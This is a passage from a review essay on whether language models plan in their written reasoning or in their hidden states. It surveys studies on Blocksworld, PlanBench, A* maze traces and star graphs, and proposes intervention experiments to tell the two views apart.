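The rotated state therefore beat the chain it came from, with about a tenth of the tokens. But this does not show that the model could have done without the words, because it had to produce a chain before the researchers could collect the states. The researchers also needed the correct answer to separate the successful states from the rest, and with Llama they tried an average of 185 states per question.

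The answer key could explain much of the improvement. Of the 25 tasks, 22 ask for yes or no, true or false, or a letter. On a yes-or-no question, the direction might contain little more than "yes". Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a program to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, but its directions did not improve accuracy. Nobody has yet found a way to get the improvement without first generating the chain and checking the results.

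The arithmetic results are more interesting because the models still wrote short calculations. In one problem, Ali has $21 and Leila gives him half of her $100. Llama answered 121 when it had to reply directly. With the rotated state, it wrote "add $21 and $50" and got 71. On GSM8K's word problems, Llama wrote 39 tokens instead of the full chain's 179 and was about as accurate, while Qwen's accuracy was seven points lower.

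The models could therefore omit much of the explanation, but they often kept the intermediate results. The experiment also supports the idea that processing a chain produces hidden states that can affect the answer, but it does not show whether those states contain a plan. Llama's state might have represented the need to add 21 and 50, or only the number 50 or 71.

### Whether agents keep to their outlines

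A match between an agent's outline and its actions is, by itself, weak evidence that the agent followed the outline. In *AURAL* (2026), an automatic judge found that 91.3% of 300 dialogue responses fully carried out the plan in their chain of thought, compared with 6.0% when the plan came from a different dialogue. But the user's request could have produced both the plan and the response. Comparing several responses to the same request would be a harder test.

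Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write a plan for each task and then act one step at a time with the plan in their context. A program checked whether the agent carried out all the steps it could score in the planned order, allowing extra actions in between. The table gives the range across the three models:

| Tasks | All plans | Plans with 4–5 steps | Plans with 6–7 steps |
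|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% |
| Mind2Web (using websites) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% |

The standard is strict because one missed step counts as failure. An agent with an independent 90% chance of carrying out each step would complete a five-step plan 59% of the time and a ten-step plan 35% of the time. Deciding whether an agent has followed a plan is also difficult. The program's agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34, and the judges' agreement with each other was 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

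The written plans changed success rates only slightly. DeepSeek-V4 completed 44% of the household tasks without a plan and 48% with one, while its success at fixing software fell from 38% to 36%. When a separate program divided the household tasks into subgoals and assigned them to the model, success rose to 84%. The model could evidently carry out the parts of a plan, but it did not do so reliably when the whole plan was simply placed in its context.

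In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs by coding agents based on four models, using plans written by the developers instead of the agent. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, fix it and test the fix. Some agents followed much of this sequence even without a plan. When the researchers removed the reproduction step, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often reproduced the bug anyway. When they moved this step after the fix, Devstral-small still tended to do it first. Much of what looks like following a plan may therefore be behavior learned in training.

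But the plan also influenced agents that did not follow it closely. Removing it reduced the success of all four models. DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan least closely of the four, yet it performed substantially worse without it.

Departing from a plan can be sensible. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy, and on Bratman's view a good reason is enough to reconsider a plan. A better measure would separate justified changes from forgotten steps. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) moves toward this by having a judge assess how well an agent follows both its original plan and its revised ones.

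Forgetting does seem to be part of the problem. When Liu and colleagues repeated the standard plan every five steps, all four models solved more problems. The original plan was still in the context, so the reminders added no new instructions. They probably helped because the models paid less attention to the plan as code, error messages and earlier reasoning accumulated.

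## Written reasoning on planning problems

It is hard to judge whether a coding agent has followed its plan. Planning researchers avoid the problem by giving models puzzles with exact rules, so a program can check every step of a written plan.

### A problem in Blocksworld

The best-known of these puzzles is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand holds one block at a time. It can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, unstack a block from another, or stack one on another. It can only take or stack onto a block that has nothing on top of it.

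Suppose C is on A, and B stands alone on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C.

| Action | Stacks afterwards, bottom block first | In the hand |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | A C; B | nothing |
| Unstack C from A | A; B | C |
| Put C on the table | A; B; C | nothing |
| Pick up B | A; C | B |
| Stack B on C | A; C B | nothing |
| Pick up A | C B | A |
| Stack A on B | C B A | nothing |

A checking program accepts any plan that obeys these rules and reaches the goal.

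The right first action depends on the whole goal. If the hand began by stacking B on C, it would meet half the goal in two actions, but it would then have to take the pile apart to reach A at the bottom. If the goal were only to have B on C, those two actions would be the best plan.

A solver can also avoid the difficulty by putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) point out in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* that this method solves every Blocksworld problem in at most twice as many actions as the shortest plan. In the example, it gives the same six actions listed in the report's table. So a correct plan does not show that the solver compared different ways of reaching the goal.

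### Chain of Thoughtlessness

Stechly and colleagues tested whether worked examples could teach such a procedure to GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Their prompts ranged from general to specific:

- The instruction "let's think step by step", which suits any problem.
- Examples that give the state before each action, the reason the rules permit it, and the state after it. This format suits any classical planning problem.
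- Examples of the unstack-and-rebuild recipe, which suits any Blocksworld problem.
- Examples of stacking only, for problems in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack.
- Examples of stacking in alphabetical order.

The table shows how often the models solved 261 stacking problems with the first four of these prompts, and with the problem alone.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
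|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| State before and after each action | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Unstack and rebuild | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Stacking only | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

The examples had two or three blocks and the test problems had up to 20. Accuracy fell sharply as the stacks grew, although the procedure stays the same. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the models had matched patterns in the examples instead of learning the procedure.

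The fall in accuracy is good evidence that these models could not apply the procedure reliably. The claim that only very specific prompts helped is less convincing, because the recipe for all Blocksworld problems helped GPT-4 almost as much as the stacking examples did, and it helped Claude more.

Small errors that add up could also explain the fall in accuracy. To test this, the researchers used long arithmetic expressions in which every intermediate result was a single digit. Only 118 different one-step sums can occur in such expressions. Every model they tested got all 118 right, yet accuracy still fell on long expressions, so they inferred that accumulated errors were not the cause. But a model that simplifies a long expression also has to find the innermost brackets and copy everything else correctly, and the 118 separate sums did not test those steps.

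### Newer models

These results are out of date. The same research group's PlanBench, a collection of planning problems that includes Blocksworld, became a standard test, and recent models have solved much of it. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) now includes runs from June to September 2026. GPT 6 Sol solved every three-block problem with all four kinds of prompt, and Claude Opus 4.8 missed only 1% with one of the four. The next table covers the larger Blocksworld problems. PDDL is the formal language planning researchers use to write problems, and the state-tracking prompt asks the model to write out the state as it goes.

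| Model | English | English, one example | English, state tracking | PDDL, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% |

The rise in accuracy from 0% to 100% may not be due to state tracking, because the 0% scores are suspicious. With one English example, the first three models had the same average scores, to two decimal places, on every measure of how their plans had failed. Models from three companies are unlikely to fail in such similar ways by chance. It is more likely that the English prompts did not match the problems that the program checked.

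Armony and colleagues find no clear evidence that models track the state while they write plans. The models' plans averaged only 3.55 legal actions before the first violation, while the shortest valid plans averaged 9.47 actions. One three-block problem, which starts in the same arrangement as the example above, can be solved in two actions by picking up B and stacking it on C. Gemma 4 26B began by picking up C, which broke the rules because C was on A, not on the table.

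The averages are weak evidence about GPT 6 Sol because they combine all the prompts, including the suspicious ones, and half of the eight models are small. GPT 6 Sol made no errors on the larger problems when it wrote out the states.

The PlanBench scores in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) should also be read with caution. On Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the puzzle by changing its words, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% and GPT-5.4 only 33.3%. But GPT-5.4 averaged 28% over four PlanBench tasks, while the smaller and older GPT-5 mini averaged 77%, so the scores may depend more on the settings than on the models' ability. Also, a language model rather than an exact checker judged the plans.

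PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses a much harder test of 360 new problems, some with hundreds of blocks, based on eight puzzles from an international planning competition. The models worked without tools, and an exact checker verified every plan.

| Solver | Problems solved out of 360 |
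|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 |
| GPT-5 | 205 |
| Best classical planner | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 |

A language model that writes one token at a time found more valid plans than the classical planners, although the planners had 30 minutes per problem on a single processor core and the models used far more computing power. Arguments that such models cannot produce long, correct plans are out of date.

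### Search traces from the wrong maze

A model that produces valid plans may still not be using its written reasoning as a plan. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models on written reasoning unrelated to the problem. They are from the same group as Stechly and colleagues, and the experiment tests the group's view that intermediate tokens can help without meaning anything to a reader.

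The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. To produce reasoning that a program could check, the researchers used A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and gives each cell *n* a score:

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

Here *g* is the number of moves from the start to the cell, and *h* is the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance from the cell to the goal, ignoring walls. A\* always explores the cell with the lowest score. Suppose the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5). The neighbouring cell (1, 4) scores 1 + 2 = 3, and (0, 3) scores 1 + 4 = 5, so A\* explores (1, 4) first.

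A\* records its search in a written trace. When it adds a cell to the list, it writes "create", the cell's coordinates and the two numbers. When it explores the cell, it writes "close" and the same details. The researchers trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes, to read a maze and write a trace followed by a path.

A program replayed each trace and rejected it if it entered a wall, jumped to a non-adjacent cell, explored a cell not on the list, or led to a different path from the one the model gave.

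One model, trained on mazes without loops, found a correct path in 79.9% of new mazes of the same kind, and 97.7% of those correct answers had a fully valid trace. For a model trained on grids with randomly placed walls, the figures were 56.2% and 81.1%. A trace can run to thousands of tokens and one error makes it invalid, so 97.7% is a high rate, though Valmeekam and colleagues emphasise the correct paths that followed invalid traces. The link between correct paths and valid traces weakened on mazes that needed longer searches than those in training. In a smaller experiment, only 51.8% of the correct answers to the hardest mazes had valid traces.

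The researchers then shuffled the traces in the training data, so that each maze kept its own correct path but came with a trace from a different maze. They trained new models on this data.

| Mazes in training | Traces in training | Correct paths, same kind of maze | Correct paths, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
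| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given, but they were more accurate than the models trained on correct traces. After further training by reinforcement learning, the swapped-trace model for mazes without loops reached 99.5% accuracy, compared with 89.6% for the correct-trace model. For mazes with random walls, the same training raised the correct-trace model's accuracy to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

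When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of swapped traces rose. They suggest that the traces need to be consistent but do not need to be correct.

The result shows that written reasoning can help without setting out the solution, but it is not evidence that the models don't plan. Each trace in the swapped data is unrelated to its maze, so a model that learned the data perfectly would write a trace with no information about the maze it was given. It would have to find the path in its hidden states, perhaps using the extra positions that the trace provides, as other models have done with rows of dots. The model might then be planning in its hidden states rather than in the text.

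It is less clear how far this applies to large reasoning models. The researchers report largely consistent results from training Qwen3 8B, an existing language model, on the same kinds of data, so the effect is not limited to small models trained from scratch. But they deliberately broke the link between problem and text, which ordinary training on human writing preserves. Reinforcement learning can also favour useful reasoning, even though it does not require reasoning to be useful. And when researchers edit the reasoning of larger models, the answers often change to fit the new content. The swapped traces show that irrelevant text can help, but they do not rule out that relevant text also helps through its meaning.

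### Two planning abilities

A single score for planning can hide large differences between the abilities it requires. In July 2026 Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, studied these differences with ACPBench-Hard, a test with eight tasks and 130 questions on each, or 1,040 in total. In the Blocksworld example, the tasks would be roughly as follows:

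| Task | Question |
|---|---|
| Applicability | Which actions are possible now? |
| Progression | What changes if the hand unstacks C? |
| Validation | Does this plan work? |
| Next action | Which action brings the goal closer? |
| Justification | Which actions could the plan do without? |
| Landmarks | What must become true in every plan that works? |
| State reachability | What can never become true? |
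| Action reachability | Which actions can never become possible? |

The researchers tested 11 open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. The models answered directly, with written reasoning, or, in most cases, as agents that kept lists of explored states and dead ends in files. To find out whether one ability could explain the results, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly depends on one ability θ and one difficulty *b*:

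*p* = σ(θ*ᵢ* − *bⱼ*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The version that best balanced fit and simplicity had two abilities and multiplied two such probabilities, one for each ability, so a model needs both. If it exceeds a question's difficulty by 3 on one ability and falls short by 3 on the other, its chance of success is about 0.95 × 0.05, or 5%. If strength in one ability could make up for weakness in the other, the chance would be about 50%.

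Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning, which means judging what an action requires and changes. It matters most for applicability, progression and validation. The second, structural enumeration, concerns which states and goals are reachable and what every route to a goal must pass through. The evidence for exactly two abilities is moderate. The two-ability version predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 84.7% for the one-ability version.

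In the researchers' regression, written reasoning raised operational reasoning by 1.81 on the θ scale and changed structural enumeration by −0.39. Larger models were also much better at operational reasoning but hardly better at structural enumeration. The files for keeping track of a search didn't help with structural enumeration either.

When the researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete and correct list of reachable states, its accuracy on state reachability rose from 56.9% with ordinary written reasoning to 70.0%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly. A false list lowered accuracy by 22.8 percentage points compared with no list, while irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, so the model did respond to the meaning of the text in this test. But the correct list did not help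 it find landmarks, so a missing list cannot explain every weakness in the second ability.

These results are a problem for the planning view, because written reasoning helped least with the questions that depend most on looking ahead. A model that can judge only the next action may write a series of permitted steps that never reaches the goal. But a planner doesn't need to know in advance which states it can reach. It can try an action, write down the result and go back after a dead end, which takes repeated operational reasoning. The study also left out the strongest proprietary models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's competition results suggest that they may be better at both kinds of question.

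### Long puzzles and accumulated errors

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that reasoning models failed completely once puzzles passed a certain size. They tested the models on Blocksworld and three other puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but its accuracy was close to zero with about eight or more.

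The length of the eight-disk solution doesn't quite explain the results, even though it takes 255 moves and one mistake ruins it. A model that completes 31 moves 97% of the time makes about one error in 1,000 moves. At that rate it would still solve the eight-disk puzzle 77% of the time, so the error rate must have risen with the size of the puzzle.

Shojaee and colleagues reply similarly. The first wrong move in the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi typically came around move 40, well within the output length limit. DeepSeek-R1 still failed when it always picked the most probable token, so random sampling did not cause the failures. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in a river-crossing puzzle with an 11-move solution.

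*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) responds that the length of a puzzle's solution is a poor measure of its difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles offer many options at each step. When the critics asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly accurate. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are well known, so a model may have learned them in training.

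Another result from Shojaee and colleagues weakens the case against planning. When they put the solution procedure in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, the models still failed at about the same point. Shojaee and colleagues see this as a sign of a deeper weakness in reasoning. It also means that the failures without the procedure can't show that the models were unable to find a plan, since giving them one made little difference.

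The models wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, although they could have written more. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes one interpretation, that the models implicitly recognised they could not finish. Shorter text is weak evidence for this, because it shows only that the models stopped earlier.

The limit has also risen since then. Corrêa and colleagues reported many valid plans of more than 200 steps, including a 1,729-step plan by GPT-5.

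### Recall and recipes

A model that solves a planning problem may have seen similar problems and solutions in training. Corrêa and colleagues tested this by replacing every name in their 360 problems with random characters. This doesn't affect a classical planner, but it removes words that a model might associate with a known puzzle. GPT-5 fell from 205 solved problems to 152 and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 245 to 231.

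Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised the puzzle anyway, from its structure. It consistently identified four of the eight puzzles, including Blocksworld, and never identified the other four. If its success depended mainly on recognising the puzzles, its score should have fallen more on the second group, but it solved seven fewer problems in each. It might still have learned something from similar problems without naming them, but simple recall is unlikely to explain this result.

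In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had models write Python programs to solve planning problems. The models sometimes did better when the problems used meaningless symbols, such as "p2 o1 o3" instead of "at dog kitchen". This counts against the idea that models depend on familiar words to retrieve a solution.

A valid plan for a large new problem shows that the model, together with its text, can work out a course of action that reaches a goal. It doesn't show whether the model searched for the plan, or whether any search happened in the text or in the model's hidden states. Gemini often solved Blocksworld problems by first putting every block on the table, and the plans themselves can sometimes reveal this method. If C is on A and the goal is only to have B on C, the method takes four actions because it moves C to the table first, while a planner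 that compared the options would need two. A score that counts both plans as correct doesn't distinguish between these approaches.

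## Experiments that could decide between the two views

An experiment can decide between the two views only if they predict different results, and "It is all next-token prediction" is compatible with any text, even a planner's. Three narrower hypotheses do rule things out:

- Local continuation: the model chooses each token from the last few tokens and familiar patterns. Neither the goal nor anything written or computed about later moves affects the choice.
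- Written plan: the model settles on a route by writing it down, and later tokens follow what the text says.
- Hidden plan: the model settles on a route in its hidden states, and any text about the route only reports it.

Local continuation is a version of the token-only view that an experiment could refute. The other two hypotheses both imply that the model plans, but they differ on where the planning happens.

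*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar test for hidden states. A model plans for a later token if a feature promotes that token in advance, and if suppressing the feature changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output. If suppression works only immediately before the token appears, the model is improvising. By this test, Gemma-2-2B improvised the carrot couplet that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned. On programming problems, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. In one program, it wrote a comma because it was going to sort by column "1", and when the researchers suppressed "1", it closed the bracket instead. The test can't decide cases where the later token is already in the prompt, which excludes most route-finding problems because the map names every point.

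### The star graph

The experiments can all use the kind of map on which Bachmann and Nagarajan found that next-token training failed, known as a star graph. Here is a made-up example with five arms leading out from a centre:

| Arm | Points, from the centre outwards |
|---|---|
| A | 50, 12, 31, 77, 90 |
| B | 50, 24, 68, 15, 43 |
| C | 50, 36, 9, 82, 61 |
| D | 50, 47, 20, 58, 6 |
| E | 50, 71, 33, 95, 18 |

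The prompt lists the 20 links in random order, followed by the start, 50, and the goal, 43. The right answer is 50, 24, 68, 15, 43. Five links lead out of 50, and nothing about them shows which one leads towards 43, so a guess at the first link is right 20% of the time. Working backwards is easy, because only 15 leads to 43, only 68 leads to 15, and only 24 leads to 68.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 such maps, and on new maps the models did no better than guessing. The models had learned only to look up each point from the one before. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer. When they supplied a random first point, most of the models followed the arm from that point to its end almost every time.

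The shortcut also removes most of the training signal for working backwards, since only the first point still requires it. Learning part of the backwards solution usually doesn't help a network predict that point. Suppose a network could learn any of ten operations at each of four steps. Only one of the 10,000 combinations would give the right first point, and a network with three of the four operations right would usually do no better than one with none. The models did learn to write the path in reverse, so they were able to learn the backwards solution.

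Later work shows that the failure depends on the details of training:

- The way the prompt presents the map matters. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure, which persisted even when the model had to predict only the first point. But when he kept each arm's links together in order and put the question before the map, all 11 training runs succeeded, with anything from two to five arms.
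- Predicting further ahead helps. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that ordinary training stayed at 50% on two-arm stars, while training a model to predict the next two tokens reached 100%. In a simplified model, they proved that this training leads the network to find the goal first and then work backwards.
- That method has limits. With five arms, according to *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), predicting several tokens failed, but training a model to predict the order of upcoming tokens gave perfect accuracy.

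In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked models for only the first point and varied the length of the arms. A small transformer with ordinary training learned to beat guessing on arms of three points but not four, which fits the original failure on arms of four. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five. GPT-5.4 managed seven with worked examples in the prompt and its written reasoning turned off. Models taught to write out the backwards search solved arms of 20 points after only 20 training updates.

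The limit on how far a model can look ahead without writing seems to come from training more than from the network's architecture. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small models learned to look at least 15 steps ahead from a mixture of easy and hard maps. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that suitable weights let a transformer with *k* layers look 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps ahead, which is 33 steps for eight layers. The proof assumes that each position can also attend to later positions, which ordinary language models can't do.

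### Five changes and their predicted results

For the experiments below, a researcher could train an open-weight model such as Qwen3-32B to write a short plan before the path:

"Step 1: 15 leads to 43. Step 2: 68 leads to 15. Path: 50, 24, 68, 15, 43."

The plan stops before it reaches 24, so the model can't copy its first move from the plan and has to look up which point leads to 68. The researcher then changes one thing and records the model's first move. The table gives the predicted share of maps on which the model takes a particular arm. The 20% figures are what guessing would give, and the 95% figures are illustrative.

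| Change | Local continuation | Written plan | Hidden plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove, misnumber or move the step markers | Arm B, 20% | Arm B, 95% | Arm B, 95% |
| Replace the plan with one for arm C | Arm C, 20% | Arm C, 95% | Arm B, 95% |
| Transplant hidden states from a run with goal 61 | Arm C, 20% | Arm C, 20% | Arm C, 95% |
| Replace the plan with filler tokens | Arm B, 20% | Arm B, 20% | Arm B, 95% |
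| Change the goal to 61 after the plan | Arm C, 20% | Arm B, 95% | Arm C, 95% |

With 200 maps, a model that guesses will usually score between 14% and 26%, so the experiments don't need to be large. Results could also fall between the two predictions, because a model might follow its text on some maps and its hidden states on others.

The model should have to give its first move immediately after the change, because otherwise it can write new reasoning to make up for it. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) removed all the reasoning for problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. DeepSeek-V3.1 still solved 46% of the problems when it could write freely, since it reasoned again from the beginning, but it solved none when it had to answer immediately.

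Local continuation is already false for any model that reliably beats 20% on the first move. It remains plausible for models that never learned the first move, and for the later moves of any model, which need only a lookup. It is still unclear whether the stronger models' plan is in the text or in the hidden states, and the answer may depend on the length of the arms. The experiments are therefore worth repeating with arms of 20 points, a length that no model in *The Depth Ceiling* could solve without writing out intermediate steps.

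### Changing only the step markers

The researcher could delete "Step 1:" and "Step 2:", relabel them "Step 4:" and "Step 1:", or move "Step 2:" into the middle of a sentence. This experiment can't distinguish a written plan from a hidden one, because neither needs the markers and the model should still take arm B in both cases. If it didn't, the model would be using the markers for more than separating sentences. For example, it might be using them to detect when the plan is complete.

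Several studies have changed markers on other tasks. *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning* (2022) varied only what separated the steps in the worked examples in a prompt. These are the accuracies on GSM8K's word problems:

| Separator | Examples with many steps | Examples with few steps |
|---|---|---|
| Line break | 58.5% | 43.0% |
| Full stop | 54.5% | 40.5% |
| Semicolon | 54.0% | 41.0% |
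| "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on | 52.0% | 42.0% |

Explicit numbering gave no advantage over line breaks, and the number of steps in the examples mattered more than the separator. All the scores are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests the test had about 200 problems, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

In *Think in Sentences*, Liu, Li and Xu (2026) added a marker after every sentence in the worked examples, which led models to write the markers too. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 73.9% to 81.7% for Qwen2-7B, but only from 95.0% to 95.3% for the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Markers at the ends of sentences worked better than markers at fixed intervals, so their position matters. But some of the benefit may come from the extra tokens. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, sentence markers raised its GSM8K score from 72.5% to 74.9%, while ten meaningless "pause"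 tokens raised it to 75.4%.

Wang, Caccia and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Language Model Reasoning with Planning Tokens*, separated these two effects. They trained models to write six extra tokens before each step. In one version the tokens were always the same, and in another they depended on the kind of step that came next. Llama 2 13B averaged 40.7% over four tests without extra tokens, 42.2% with identical ones and 43.9% with the best step-specific ones. For the smaller Phi 1.5, identical tokens provided almost all the benefit. Extra tokens can therefore help by giving the model more computation. In some models they can also help by carrying information about the next step, which makes them a very small written plan.

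None of these studies labels steps with the wrong numbers. Doing so would be useful because it would change the markers' content without changing the number or position of tokens.

The main confound is that a marker can cue something other than a step. In one set of mathematics solutions that *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) cites, about 90% of occurrences of "Wait" followed a blank line, so deleting blank lines might also reduce self-correction. Markers also affect lookups. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), separating examples with a line break instead of a space raised a model's attention to the correct entry in a list by 25%. As a control, the researcher could make the same marker changes on maps where the prompt already gives the first move. If the model then makes more mistakes on the later moves, the markers help it look up links, and the result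 is weak evidence about planning.

Another test changes the order of the steps, which disturbs more than the markers. Chen and colleagues shuffled the lines of finished chains of thought and asked for the answer. On AIME, accuracy changed by no more than about one percentage point in any of three models. A finished mathematical solution usually states its answer, and a model can find it wherever the line is. The paper's summary puts the loss below half a point in every subject, but its table shows larger losses on programming problems, from 55.9% to 46.3% for OLMo and from 50.3% to 43.4% for gpt-oss.

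Order seems to matter more when a model is learning to reason. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that corrupting 70% of the digits in the training examples lowered average accuracy by only 4.3 points, while disturbing the structure of the steps lowered it much more.

### Replacing the written plan

Here the goal in the prompt remains 43, but the researcher replaces the model's plan with "Step 1: 82 leads to 61. Step 2: 9 leads to 82." A model that follows the text will move to 36, on arm C, whereas one that has already settled on a route in its hidden states will move to 24. The researcher should replace the whole plan, because *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* found that deleting or rewriting a single step rarely changed the outcome.

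The model might also follow the last number it read instead of the plan. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) raises this problem for studies that corrupt chains of thought. In one of its tests, on 500 word problems, every step in the chain of thought is correct but the last sentence states a wrong answer. A model that gives this wrong answer may only have copied it. Leaving the first move out of the plan prevents direct copying, but the model could still look up whichever point came last. To check this, the researcher could add "20 is also on the map" after the plan. The model will still take arm C if it follows the plan, but will take arm D if it follows the last number.

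Another difficulty is that a model that checks the plan may find that it leads to 61 and reject it. It would then take arm B without having chosen it in advance. Leaving out the line that mentions 61 would make the mismatch harder to detect, especially on long arms.

Two studies come close to this experiment:

- *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) gave models a list of swaps to apply to four letters in boxes, and replaced the written arrangement partway through with a different one. Larger models followed the written steps more, whatever their later training. But the altered text was a record of the current state, not a choice of where to go.
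- *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) trained models on star graphs with a written subgoal before the path, and one version solved longer problems. The remaining step would be to give such a model a subgoal on the wrong arm.

### Transplanting hidden states

The researcher runs the model twice on the same map, with goal 43 in one run and goal 61 in the other. Both runs then contain the same neutral sentence, "Step 1: Read the links." At the line break after it, the researcher copies the hidden states from the goal-61 run into the goal-43 run and asks for the first move. If those states contain a chosen route, the model should take arm C.

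A successful transplant alone would not prove this. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) warns that replacing a whole hidden state can transfer several properties at once. Here, the state might contain only the goal, 61, from which later layers work out the arm. A different donor map can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose 61 is at the end of an arm that begins with 47 on the donor map. If the transplanted state carries the goal, the model will move to 36, which leads to 61 on its own map. If the state carries the chosen move, the model will move to 47.

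The researcher also has to rule out the possibility that any disturbance would change the move. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) uses a suitable control. It replaces each transplanted state with increasingly random versions of the same size and checks whether the effect disappears.

A failed transplant would be hard to interpret, because the prompt still contains 43 and the model could work out the route again. It would be better to replace the states at every position after the goal, and at several layers. Mehrafarin and Konstas kept states from only three late layers because each extra layer required more computing resources. A 32-layer model may have used its choice of arm well before layer 27. They also transplanted states only within a single question. The couplet experiments are closer to the design proposed here, since they moved hidden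 states between poems with different rhymes.

### Replacing the plan with filler

If the written plan takes up 20 tokens, the researcher replaces it with 20 dots. The success rate of a model that relies on the text will fall to 20%, while a model with a hidden plan will still take arm B. On short arms, a correct choice with dots would show only that the model can do without the words. The separate experiment with the replaced plan can test whether it still uses them when they are there.

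Dots can also affect performance for reasons unrelated to planning. They add computation, which may help, but they may also hurt a model that has always been trained with a plan in that place. Suitable controls are a version with no text, a version with a plan copied from a different map, and a model with equal training on dots.

In a related test on AIME, Chen and colleagues replaced every reasoning token with a random one, and accuracy fell from 78–91% to 0–13%. This is weaker evidence for a written plan than it seems, because the original reasoning usually contained the answer. Using a plan for the star graph that omits the first move avoids this problem.

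### Changing the goal midway

After the model writes its plan for 43, the researcher adds "The goal is now 61." If the model has to move immediately, it will take arm B if it follows the written plan, but can switch to arm C if it has a hidden plan. In a second version, the model may write before moving. A model that uses text to plan should write a new plan and follow it to arm C.

The new sentence puts 61 close to the end of the context, so the model might respond to the number rather than to the change of goal. The control sentence is "61 is also the end of an arm", which should leave the model on arm B. If the model takes arm C after both sentences, it is only reacting to the number.

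Different arms of the star graph share only the centre, so it can't show whether a model revises its plan or starts again. Huang and colleagues also used a tree, in which the path branches at every point. There, the new goal could lie beyond the same first turn as the old one, and a model that revises its plan would keep that turn and change the rest.

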